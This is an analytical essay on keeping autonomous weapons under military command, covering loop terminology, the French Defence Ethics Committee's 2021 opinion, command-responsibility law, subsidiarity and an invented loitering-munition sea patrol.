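# Keeping autonomous weapons under military command: delegation, override, counter-orders and reporting

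## Autonomous weapons and the chain of command

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Some are decades old, such as the guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Newer ones include small drones that circle over an area and dive on whatever matches a stored description. Armed forces act through a chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates through which orders pass down and reports pass up. A soldier who opens fire does so under orders, can receive new ones, and has to account afterwards for what happened. French and American writers on defence differ noticeably on whether and how commanders can hold a weapon that finds its targets by software to the same discipline.

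### Orders down, reports up

In a navy at war, the government sets an aim, such as keeping a strait open. An admiral turns the aim into missions for the ships, a captain turns the mission into orders for the officer at the weapons console, and that officer fires or holds fire. At each level, one named person gives the orders and answers for them. Information travels back up the chain. The officer reports what the radar showed and what the missile hit, and the captain passes on what the admiral needs. The quality of the next order depends on those reports.

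French law codifies much of the chain of command. The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister, collects the rules in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021). Soldiers must obey their superiors and are responsible for carrying out their missions, while commanders are fully responsible for the orders they give. Superiors may not give unlawful orders, and subordinates may not carry them out. Each operation order specifies who is responsible for opening fire, given the theatre, the mission and the surroundings. Military leaders answer for armed engagements under the authority of the president and the government.

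Reporting up the chain also matters legally. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take the reasonable measures in their power to prevent or punish them. The rule rests on the assumptions that commanders have some way of knowing about crimes and that the forces below them consist of people, who can commit crimes. A machine can't commit a crime, and the Committee says bluntly that the weapon is a thing and that nobody can attribute responsibility to it. If a machine does what a gunner used to do, the gunner's share of the responsibility has to fall on someone else in the chain or on the people who designed the weapon.

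### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on a target. Military people call it the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the kill chain, as Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Writers divide the sequence in different ways, but six steps are enough here.

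Suppose a warship is looking for enemy ships. First a sensor *detects* an echo or a radio emission. Then a person or a computer *classifies* the source as a frigate, a ferry or a fishing boat. A person or a computer *selects* one of the objects on the screen as the target. A person with the right to do so *authorises* the attack. The weapon *fires*. Afterwards somebody *assesses* what it hit and whether the target is still a threat.

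A remotely operated weapon leaves all six steps to people. The French Committee's example is the Reaper drone, whose crew does from a distance what a crew on board would do, with some automatic help in flying. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the target and launches a missile, which then steers itself the rest of the way. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop", because the attack can't go ahead until a person has acted. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can run through the sequence by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on US warships both have such a mode, which their designers added for raids too large for human operators to handle. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon can run through the sequence without anyone having to watch it.

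| Step | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous (in the loop) | Supervised (on the loop) | Unsupervised (out of the loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, using the machine's sensors | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Person | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Authorise | Person, for each attack | Person, for each target or specific group | Person, by switching the mode on | Person, before launch |
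| Fire | Person | Person launches, machine guides | Machine, unless a person halts it | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person | Person | Person, if any data come back |

As the fourth row shows, a person authorises the attack in every column, but in the last two the person does so before any sensor has picked up the target. According to Work, a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target and then activates the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. A captain who orders a missile onto a particular frigate has made a judgement about that frigate, while one who switches on an autonomous weapon has judged a description of a target and the area of sea or sky in which things may come to match it.

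The vocabulary is less settled than the table suggests. The French forces' joint doctrine centre uses "supervised" for a system that automates basic tasks while an operator decides the important ones (its example is an aircraft's autopilot). Such a system has much less autonomy than a gun that fires unless someone stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons either.

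American thinking may be moving towards the right-hand side of the table. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now envisages a move from systems in which a human starts the action to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The passage is from a chapter on the future, so it is more a forecast than a permission. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

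### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition at the head of this section follows the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service points out that the definition depends on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and very little on how sophisticated the technology is, so a fairly simple machine can qualify.

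The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew has activated it, it detects, classifies and engages targets without human intervention, within a narrow, preset framework. The French Defence Ethics Committee uses the gun to show what happens to responsibility when something goes wrong. With an ordinary weapon, investigators would begin with the person who decided to fire. If a system like the Phalanx shot down an aircraft that was not hostile, the inquiry would extend up the chain of command and then to the manufacturer. Investigators would have to ask who chose to use the system in that environment, whether those people knew it could make such an error, whether the deployment followed doctrine, and whether the designers had documented the risk.

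Loitering munitions are the other standard example. These small flying weapons stay over an area until they find a target, then destroy themselves in the attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Israeli Harpy could detect and attack enemy radars in the early 1990s, which arguably made it autonomous under the US definition. The same article describes the V2U, a Russian munition of 2025 that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Much of what outsiders know about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, so reports of its capabilities warrant some caution.

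Not every loitering munition is an autonomous weapon, and whether a particular model counts as one can depend on how it is used. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision once the drone has identified a possible target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its technical capacity to do so. This helps the chain of command, because if autonomy is partly a mode that somebody switches on, then somebody ordered it and can be asked about the order.

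The French Committee objects to human vocabulary for machines as misleading, because what is called autonomy is automation, carried out by software whose rules people wrote. When a weapon "selects" a target, its software has compared sensor readings with stored criteria and found a match. That comparison is nothing like a soldier's understanding of an order, so a commander can't count on the weapon to understand the order's purpose.

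### The claim under examination

In a chapter on military robots, Gérard de Boisboissel writes that any machine with some autonomy must be subordinate to the commanders who use it, through "orders, counter orders and reporting". He adds that leaders must be able at any time to regain control of a robot and take it out of the "autonomous mode" they had authorised.

De Boisboissel is a research engineer at the CReC, the research centre of the French army's officer schools at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, where he also directs an observatory on new technologies for the armed forces. He has worked on the subject since early in the debate, when he edited a collection on robots in war, *La guerre robotisée* (2012), with Danet and Hanon. He writes as a researcher, and his paper on infantry fighting alongside robots, *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé* (2022), carries a notice that it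 is not an official position of the army.

The three parts of his formula require different things. To stay within an order, a weapon needs only software that keeps to the limits its commander set before launch. To receive a counter-order, which cancels or changes an earlier order, it needs a working receiver in flight. Reporting requires a transmitter and someone with time to read the reports. A weapon could easily meet the first requirement but not the other two.

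Work also wants the weapon under command, but he disagrees with de Boisboissel about whether command must continue after launch, the question raised by most of the difficult cases. CNAS published seven principles under Work's name, and the first two are close to de Boisboissel's position: a responsible human chain of command must guide and oversee any use of these weapons, and only people may decide to start a sequence that could kill. But Work then argues that once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, and that a blanket rule requiring live supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off would be neither realistic nor desirable. He gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles. They strike within seconds, and checking each one would take 40 operators.

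The Defence Ethics Committee's position is closer to de Boisboissel's. In its opinion of April 2021, it rejected weapons able to change their own rules of operation and accepted, under conditions, weapons that stay within limits set by the command. Its 18 members at the time included a former chief of the defence staff, a neurologist, a historian, an aerospace engineer and the head of a banking group. Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, had created the Committee on 10 January 2020, and its first opinion dealt with the "augmented soldier", according to IRSEM (2021), the ministry's institute for strategic research. Under the rules of the Ministère des Armées, the Committee's president must come from outside the ministry's active staff, and the Committee may take up questions on its own initiative. It informs ministers and generals, who remain free to disagree.

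### The sea patrol, an invented example

It is easy to agree with general statements about control without thinking them through, so this invented example uses specific numbers. A naval commander sends out twelve loitering munitions to hunt warships in a 20 km by 20 km area of sea. An operator launches them. They may search for two hours and may attack only warships that emit one named radar signal. They fly at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), and each begins its final attack run 2 km from the target.

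The hypothetical case has real precedents. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew to a ship's expected position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached in the meantime. The Navy never used it in combat. A later American weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, was designed to search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers on land. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended attacks, a fear that grew with the area and duration of the search. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. The search box in the hypothetical case covers 400 square kilometres, two and a half times as much, but twelve munitions share it.

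The example is otherwise favorable to autonomous weapons, because the open sea holds few civilians compared with a city. De Boisboissel counts naval combat, within limits of time and space and with operators in control, among the cases where lethal autonomous weapons are justifiable. Under the US definitions, the patrol would probably still count as autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and the directive gives a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as an example. "Any warship in this box with this radar" describes a class of ships, some of which may not have arrived yet. According to Just Security, however, the Pentagon has never made clear how tightly bounded a group must be, so the patrol could arguably count as semi-autonomous.

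A munition crosses the box in 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes, and can fly 360 km in its two hours. A warship at 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, crosses the same box in roughly 22 minutes. Ships can therefore enter and leave several times while the order stands, and a commander who gives it at ten o'clock has no list of the vessels that will be there at half past eleven. The radar signal narrows the possible targets, but it identifies only a type of radar, which a neutral navy may also have bought. The munition covers the last 2 km in 40 seconds. If someone learns of a mistake after this final run has begun, they must reach the operator, and the operator's message must reach the munition, in what remains of those 40 seconds.

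## What it means for a weapon to be subordinate

A weapon is subordinate if it acts only within orders and if the people entitled to command it can redirect or stop it. The twelve munitions of the sea patrol are subordinate if they stay inside their box, attack only ships with the named radar, and turn back when the operator sends a recall signal, even though nobody approves the individual attacks. Without radio receivers, they would meet only the first condition, and Work and de Boisboissel disagree about whether that is enough.

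### Subordination, the loop and "meaningful human control"

Whether a weapon is subordinate depends on whose orders it carries out, which is a separate question from whether it has a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in each attack. The patrol shows a subordinate weapon with no human in the loop. A weapon can also have a human in the loop without being subordinate. This would happen if an enemy broke into the control link of an armed drone and fired its missiles by hand, a kind of diversion that the Defence Ethics Committee counts among the risks of digital weapons. A person would have approved every shot, but the drone would have left its chain of command.

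"Meaningful human control" is harder to separate from subordination because it has no agreed meaning. The phrase became common in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The US delegation objected that it was ambiguous, and US policy asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, tries to make the term usable in *Command Responsibility*. He points out that commanders control and answer for the operation as a whole, and have never controlled each pull of the trigger. He defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly, and derives three requirements from it. Commanders must understand what the weapon can and can't do and pass this on to their forces, they must at least be able to limit where and when it operates,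 and they must be able to investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

Miller considers a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might also need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as areas where the weapon may not fire, or have a person supervise it. The commander needs more control as the danger to civilians grows. On an empty enough road, a weapon that nobody can contact after launch could still be under meaningful human control.

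Miller's standard is weaker than subordination in one respect, since it doesn't always include the power to stop the weapon. It is stronger in another, because it requires commanders to understand the weapon, and a commander can have a working stop button for a machine they don't understand. The Committee comes closer to combining the two. It accepts that humans may control a weapon by supervising its high-level goals without directly monitoring its combat actions, but soldiers must then have enough information to follow the mission, predict what the system will do and take over when necessary.

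### The two French categories

The Committee's opinion depends on a distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon, which the opinion calls a LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon system), has programming that lets it change its own operating rules, especially those for attacking targets, and so go beyond the limits of its mission. It can also compute decisions and act on them without the command assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon can't take lethal initiatives that would alter its field of action. After assessing the situation, the command may assign it tasks as serious as identifying, classifying and attacking targets, within limits of time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders giving up their own duties to assess the situation and to report.

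Much of what the US directive would call an autonomous weapon is only partially autonomous under the French definitions, and the sea patrol is a clear example. *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, by Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the Committee that drafted the opinion, gives real examples of partially autonomous weapons. They include the Israeli Harop loitering munition, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the American drone ship Sea Hunter. A naval mine belongs to neither French category because it has one main sensor and one reaction and, in the Committee's view, makes no decisions.

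France's joint military doctrine centre defines a fully autonomous system as one that has "no relationship of subordination with the chain of command", so nobody can control or deactivate it. The Committee reproduces this definition. Both the centre and a 2020 parliamentary report held that no such system existed yet.

The French government had already renounced these weapons, and the Committee agreed, reasoning that they would break the chain of command. They would also conflict with a principle the Committee draws from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the French constitution, that the country's political leaders must be free to decide how the armed forces are used. A president would lose that freedom if a weapon went on attacking after being ordered to halt. The Committee also thought no one could be sure that such weapons would comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect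 civilians and limit how armies fight. It gives the example of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers don't always resolve that dilemma the same way, so a programmer has no settled answer to encode. The Committee considered these weapons contrary to the honour, dignity and humanity to which French soldiers commit themselves, and feared that having machines open fire could cause an identity crisis in the forces. It wanted France to refuse to make or export them as well, while continuing research into how to defend against them.

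The Committee's case for accepting partially autonomous weapons but refusing weapons that can rewrite their own rules has to rest on the chain of command and on political leaders' freedom to use, redirect and withdraw their forces. The other reasons apply to both kinds of weapon. A partially autonomous weapon could meet the same childlike gunman. If giving a machine the task of opening fire offends a soldier's dignity, it presumably does so whether or not the machine can rewrite its rules, yet the Committee holds that using partially autonomous weapons is not in itself contrary to military honour.

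Jeangène Vilmer himself raises the objection that, by defining autonomous weapons so narrowly, France may have given up something no army wants and made the weapons armies do want look respectable. He calls the concern legitimate, but answers that the Committee meant to make the debate more rigorous and that partially autonomous weapons are acceptable only under conditions. This seems to concede too much to be a rebuttal, particularly as he also reports the common view that full autonomy would make a weapon unpredictable and so militarily useless. France gives up little by refusing fully autonomous weapons, so restraint depends almost entirely on the conditions it sets for partially autonomous ones.

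### A boundary that rests on safeguards

The line between the categories is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Some experts told the Committee that a machine able to "modify its own programming" is a contradiction in terms, because a person would have had to program that ability. The Committee partly agrees, and insists that people write all of a system's rules, including any rule that authorises the system to disregard the others. The weapon that the Committee refuses is defined, on a literal reading, by its ability to change its own rules, yet the Committee allows a partially autonomous weapon to carry machine-learning software that can change its own rules during a mission. It requires that the chain of command prevail and that clear rules govern any learning during a mission, and it prefers machine learning to happen off-line, where people keep control of the data and the changes.

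The Committee goes further in paragraph 55 of the opinion, where it says it can't rule out exceptional cases in which going beyond the specification would bring an operational advantage and be acceptable to the command. If a frigate with the named radar leaves the patrol's box with a munition three kilometres behind it, a commander might well want the munition to follow. The munition would still be acting within orders if it pursued the frigate after the operator sent new limits, but the Committee forbids its software from extending the box by itself, even though the flight path and the wreck would be the same.

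The Committee therefore concludes that the distinction must depend on safeguards as well as on people using the weapon properly. These safeguards include devices that prevent misuse, technical certification, and limits built into the design. This is a sensible answer, but it makes the distinction hard for outsiders to verify. Nobody can tell which category a munition belongs to by watching it fly, and a software update could move it from one to the other. An outsider who wanted to verify the French promise would need access to the code and the certification files.

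### The argument from responsibility

The Committee doesn't set out its case as a formal argument, but its reasons about command can be put in four steps:

1. Military force needs political authority.
2. Each use of force needs a person who answers for it.
3. A person answers only for what they could direct and stop.
4. So commanders must be able to direct and stop any weapon they use.

Few people would dispute that military force needs political authority. Soldiers may kill enemies in combat because the state has sent them and the law permits it. A soldier under fire can also act in self-defence without waiting for a minister's approval, but that right belongs to a person with a life to protect, so it doesn't extend to a munition. It is harder to say how long political authority lasts. Suppose a weapon begins a two-hour patrol at ten o'clock and the government agrees a ceasefire at eleven.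 Are the weapon's attacks at half past eleven still authorised? Someone who thinks that authority at launch is enough can accept a weapon that nobody can recall, but someone who thinks that political leaders must be able to change their minds can't easily accept one, at least when it flies for that long.

The need for a responsible person also has wide support. President Macron gave it as his reason for opposing fully autonomous weapons in 2018, saying "you need someone to take responsibility for it" (quoted in Jeangène Vilmer). *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro 2023) takes up Peter Asaro's explanation of why the machine can't be that person. Authority to use force passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and a responsible human receives it at each level. A weapon can't receive it, so in the patrol the authority stops with the people who order and carry out the launch.

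It's less clear what counts as one "use" of force. The patrol involves one launch order and perhaps twelve attacks, and a single commander can answer for all of them, as for an artillery barrage. A commander can also answer for an attack without being guilty of anything. Miller describes a satellite-guided bomb that hits a civilian building because of an unexpected fault in its guidance. The commander reasonably relied on a tested weapon and has probably broken no law, but must still have the incident investigated and prevent it from happening again. If every use of force needed a person who could be guilty when it went wrong, armies would have to give up guided bombs, so the requirement is reasonable only if it means that somebody must explain what happened and act on it.

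The claim that people answer only for what they could direct and stop is the weakest of the three. A gunner can't stop a shell in the air, but nobody thinks this excuses the gunner from responsibility for where it lands. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, discuss Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's network had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators couldn't communicate with it once it was inside. It would be odd to conclude that they weren't responsible for anything it did. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, a reasonable commander would not release a weapon into a setting where they can't control it, can't reliably predict what it will do or haven't tested it. A commander who does so can be at fault for the release itself.

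A better version would be that people answer for what they could have foreseen or prevented. This supports a more modest conclusion, that commanders must be able to direct every weapon by setting its limits beforehand, and to stop those whose effects they can't foresee well enough at launch. The gunner's shell lands soon after firing, in conditions the gunner knows. At ten o'clock, the patrol's commander doesn't know which ships will be in the box at half past eleven, and a stop signal makes up for some of that ignorance. Work's bomb passes this test without a stop signal, because its 40 submunitions all strike within seconds. I expect two hours over open water without one to be borderline and two hours over a busy strait to fail, although the argument gives no exact limit.

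Political authority is a stronger reason than responsibility for keeping the power to stop a weapon. However thoroughly engineers test the munitions, a commander can't learn from those tests whether the government will agree to a ceasefire at eleven.

### Is the commander a superior in law?

International law can hold people responsible for what others do under their command, a doctrine called command responsibility or superior responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains one version. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers commanders' duties to prevent and, where necessary, suppress and report breaches of the law by "members of the armed forces under their command and other persons under their control". If an autonomous weapon counted as a subordinate under these rules, its commander could be criminally liable for failing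 to prevent its "crimes", even without intending them.

Buchan and Tsagourias defend roughly this view for cyber weapons (software that attacks computer networks). They argue that a weapon within an organised system of command and control has much the same relationship to its commander as a soldier does, except that the commander controls it by technical means. They rely on the signs of effective control that judges at the International Criminal Court listed in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, which include the power to issue orders, to ensure that forces comply with them, and to send forces into an area and withdraw them. A commander can do most of this with software, but whether it amounts to effective control depends on the weapon's design, above all on how far the commander can monitor and override it.

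The doctrine also requires that a subordinate has committed or is about to commit a crime, and crimes normally involve a state of mind as well as an act. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that software could meet the mental requirement because it can register circumstances and compute consequences, but they prefer to treat the outward act as enough. They compare the weapon to a soldier with a mental impairment who kills civilians. A commander who could have prevented the killing has no excuse, even though the soldier may have one.

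Spadaro rejects the comparison between weapon and soldier at almost every point. She observes that commanders can replace, withdraw and limit any weapon, but nobody calls a rifle a subordinate for that reason. Other signs on the court's list, such as a shared ideology or the power to promote and discipline members of the force, make sense only for people. A machine can never form criminal intent, whereas a soldier too impaired to form it is an exception. A superior must also punish crimes or refer them for prosecution, and nobody can punish or prosecute a munition. Buchan and Tsagourias read the duty to "repress" crimes more broadly, so that repairing the software or withdrawing the weapon would satisfy it. In Spadaro's view, this reading discards duties integral to the doctrine.

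Spadaro's reading of existing law is more convincing. Article 87 is about persons, and the Committee also treats the weapon as a thing. Buchan and Tsagourias's extension of the doctrine would also fail to cover the case that worries people most, a rogue weapon that pursues a goal outside the framework of command. They accept that such a weapon is beyond its commander's effective control and so outside the doctrine. A weapon can be subordinate in the practical sense, by acting within orders and responding to new ones, without having a soldier's legal status.

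The doctrine still applies to the people around the weapon. If an operator commits a war crime with the patrol and the commander could have prevented it, the commander may be liable. But Spadaro points out that the superior's liability derives from the subordinate's crime, so if the weapon's autonomy means that the operator lacked the necessary intent, neither is guilty under this doctrine. Critics of autonomous weapons call this the accountability gap. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Spadaro quotes, thinks it would be unjust to fill the gap by convicting commanders for acts of a machine that they could neither predict nor punish.

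Others think the problem is smaller than it looks. Kevin Jon Heller, also a legal scholar, has argued that critics overstate the gap. Jeangène Vilmer concedes that responsibility will be harder to establish when manufacturers, programmers and commanders all contribute to what a weapon does, but notes that investigators face the same difficulty after a crash on autopilot. He follows Marco Sassòli, an expert on the law of war, in holding that a machine's decision doesn't break the causal chain. This rebuts the claim that nobody could trace the harm to a person, but it is a weaker reply to Crootof, because a person can cause harm without being to blame for it.

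Miller argues that an unforeseeable failure can happen only once, because after that the commander has been warned. Commanders who neglect to investigate, or who keep using the weapon as before, can then be criminally liable for their own failure. Spadaro agrees that the first malfunction puts both operator and superior on notice, and that the superior may have to suspend the system's use until engineers have corrected it. Miller adds that investigators must be able to find out why the software acted as it did, which is often difficult or impossible with current AI. If they can't, commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

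The reply works better for weapons used one at a time. All twelve munitions in the patrol run the same software, so if one mistakes a neutral frigate for an enemy one, several may make the same mistake within minutes, before anyone learns of the first strike. The commander gets the benefit of the "first time" for all of those attacks unless news of the first strike comes back and a stop signal can still reach the munitions in the air.

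## Subsidiarity: the case for delegating tasks to machines

Commanders delegate most of their work to subordinates, and de Boisboissel uses this practice to explain how they may delegate tasks to machines. He appeals to subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level able to make a decision should make it, while the higher level can still step in. An admiral who follows this principle lets each captain choose their ship's course, and intervenes only when a captain can't cope or is putting the wider plan at risk.

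### From social thought to army doctrine

The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help. The idea has roots in the natural law philosophy of Thomas Aquinas, and the Italian Jesuit Luigi Taparelli developed it in a treatise in the early 1840s. Pope Pius XI gave it its best-known form in *Quadragesimo anno*, a May 1931 encyclical that attacked both unrestrained capitalism and Soviet communism. He wanted the state to support families, local communities and associations without taking over what they could do for themselves. Part of the reason was moral, since people lose something when others make every decision for them.

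The French army's reasons are more practical. The Armée de Terre's manual for tactical leaders, *L'exercice du commandement en opérations pour les chefs tactiques* (2010), treats subsidiarity as a way to get better results from subordinates' initiative. Under the manual, leaders check that initiative through systematic reports but avoid "at all costs" meddling in how the level below does its job, and they remain responsible for the orders they gave. The joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2013), listed stronger subsidiarity among five priorities for the French forces. Some of the older moral idea also survives. According to a summary by IRSEM (2015), Bertrand Epstein argued in 2014 that subsidiarity unites discipline and freedom because an organisation's wealth lies in its people.

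Only the practical reason applies to machines. A lieutenant has some grounds for complaint if a superior makes every decision, but a commander who withholds a task from a munition wrongs nobody. Delegating to a weapon can therefore be justified only by its results.

### Mission command

Mission command is the style of leadership that puts subsidiarity into practice: the superior states the aim and the subordinate chooses the means. It goes back to the Prussian military reforms of the 19th century, and soldiers still often use its German name, *Auftragstaktik*. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal* that draws on sources up to April 2025, traces it mainly to technology. Armies had begun to move so fast and over such distances that nobody could direct a whole battle from the centre. (The article also points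 to a more nuanced history, which disputes some modern readings of the Prussian model.)

French officers call the same style command by objective, as opposed to command by order, in which the superior also specifies how to carry out the task. The army manual's example of freedom within an aim comes from November 1944, when General Leclerc was advancing on Strasbourg. He ordered an officer named Rouvillois to get behind the Saverne pass by a route through the Vosges mountains, and allowed him to switch to an easier route if he found one. Rouvillois crossed about 20 km north of the planned pass, and his group reached Strasbourg first.

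Machines seem to fit this pattern quite well. De Boisboissel gives the example of a robot lawnmower, whose owner knows that it will mow the lawn but not what path it will take. Specifying the "what" but not the "how" is close to NATO's definition of mission command. But Rouvillois also knew why Leclerc wanted him behind the pass, so he could tell that a different crossing would work just as well. The mower has no information about why its owner wants short grass, so it would still mow if the owner had decided to let the wildflowers grow.

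The article in *The Defence Horizon Journal* warns against reducing mission command to delegated execution, since even the rigid Russian style leaves execution to subordinates. By that standard, the sea patrol is under command by order, because its commander fixes the type of target, the area and the time, and the software computes only the search path and the attack run. Under French army doctrine, command by order can still suit an action confined to a small area and a short time, as the patrol is.

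### De Boisboissel's argument

De Boisboissel makes his case for delegation in a few sentences, and some of its steps are implicit. It can be set out as follows:

1. Military leaders must control the action, and therefore the units and equipment they use.
2. They entrust missions to units and equipment in which they have confidence.
3. That confidence is the basis of subsidiarity.
4. A leader can entrust a task to a machine in the same way only if the leader can take it back at any time.
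5. So a machine with some autonomy must be subject to orders, counter-orders and reporting.

The first premise, that leaders must control their equipment, implies that they must control their autonomous weapons, but it doesn't settle what sort of control they need. A commander who limits a weapon before launch controls it in one sense, and Work would accept that as enough for many weapons. To conclude that leaders must be able to recall a weapon "at any time", de Boisboissel needs to add that control must last as long as the mission does.

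Confidence doesn't imply that addition, and even seems to count against it. The more a leader trusts a subordinate, the less reason the leader has to stay able to intervene, and the French army manual tells leaders not to interfere. A superior has the right to recall a lieutenant, but armies have always sent officers on missions where no message could reach them. Nobody concludes that those officers had no real delegation, and it is not clear why a machine should be different.

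The best answer is that "confidence" has two meanings here. Confidence in a piece of equipment means expecting it to do what its user sets it to do. Confidence in an officer also includes expecting the officer to notice when the order has stopped making sense. If a machine can't notice this, somebody else has to, and that person needs a way to act on it. With this premise added, the fourth step follows from the others, and recall substitutes for the judgement that the machine lacks.

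The conclusion about counter-orders then follows easily, since taking a task back is a counter-order. The conclusion about reporting also assumes that the leader depends on the machine to learn that something has changed, which is only partly true. The leader would hear of a ceasefire from the government, but the machine might be the only source of a report that a munition had mistaken a trawler for a frigate.

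### Delegated authority and assigned tasks

De Boisboissel speaks of delegating both "tasks" and "missions" to machines. The Defence Ethics Committee uses the term "delegation" more carefully, following the French forces' joint glossary. There, delegation means that a commander gives a lower commander a clearly determined part of his or her authority, which is the right to take a decision. A partially autonomous weapon receives no such authority. The command assigns it only "the computation and execution of tasks", even when the task is an attack.

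The French army manual also uses an episode from the Algerian war to show how much delegated authority can include. In April 1958 Colonel Buchoud, who commanded a parachute regiment near the Tunisian border, received intelligence that contradicted what he had been told earlier. He sent his general a message saying that he had cancelled the planned operation and started another, and asked him to move several other units to support it. The manual calls this rather cavalier, but says the general accepted such behaviour as long as the orders were clear and the intention fitted the situation.

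If a weapon's software had done what Buchoud did, the Committee would have classed the weapon as fully autonomous and rejected it. So French doctrine values conduct in an officer that French policy forbids in a machine. These positions are consistent because Buchoud had authority to exercise and could answer for using it. Subsidiarity therefore extends to machines only in a much reduced form, in which they take over the lower level's work but not the discretion that was the reason for consulting that level.

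The distinction is more than verbal because it settles whose decision the attack was, even though no person chooses the particular frigate when a munition picks one out of three. A general can say of Buchoud's operation, "I left that to him," but the patrol's commander can't say this of a munition, because the commander never gave up the authority to attack. The distinction doesn't establish that assigning the task was wise, and the Committee doesn't claim that it does. The Committee asks whether the command can legitimately assign targeting and opening fire to a machine, and on what basis, and leaves the answer to a risk analysis for each function.

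### A lieutenant and a munition with the same order

Suppose the sea patrol is there to protect a convoy due to cross the area at noon. At ten, the commander orders a lieutenant in a missile boat to attack any warship in the box that emits the named radar signal. The commander gives the twelve munitions the same order through the operator. At eleven, the convoy turns back. Ten minutes later, a ferry hits a mine, and an enemy frigate with the named radar stops to pick up the passengers.

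The lieutenant knows about the convoy because the commander explained the purpose of the order. Before setting out, the lieutenant will also have explained the mission back to the commander, so that the commander could correct any misunderstanding. Soldiers call this a backbrief. An operator can check that a munition holds the right coordinates and the right signal, but the munition stores no purpose to check. Adding a line of text about the convoy to its software would make no difference unless the designers also gave the munition a way to detect that the convoy had turned back and a rule for what to do then.

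Even knowing the aim, the lieutenant has a hard decision to make. The frigate is still an enemy warship, and sinking it might be useful later, but it now carries several hundred civilians. Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A sensible lieutenant would probably hold fire and call the commander, whereas a munition that detected the signal would attack. Engineers could deal with this case by adding a camera and a rule against attacking ships surrounded by lifeboats, but enemy captains could learn to lower their lifeboats whenever they felt threatened, and each new unforeseen situation would need another rule.

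In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter in a book on military AI, Schraagen argues that the difficulty lies more in interpreting what is detected than in detecting it. His example is a driver who has priority but gives way to a cyclist who is approaching fast and avoiding eye contact, because the driver has inferred what the cyclist means to do. Schraagen thought self-driving cars were far from managing such exchanges. Driverless taxis have since spread in several American cities, which weakens the example. However, an enemy frigate is harder to interpret than a cyclist because its crew may be trying to mislead observers.

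The lieutenant can also face punishment. The French army manual describes how General de Lattre, on arriving in Indochina, forbade withdrawal from even the smallest post. One of his generals allowed the evacuation of an isolated post on the Chinese border and was on a plane to France the same evening. De Lattre had told his officers that he had no time for justice, "only for examples". Destroying a faulty munition would not set an example for the other eleven. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* concedes that the wish for someone to punish may start as an emotion, but defends it as part of protecting people from arbitrary state power.

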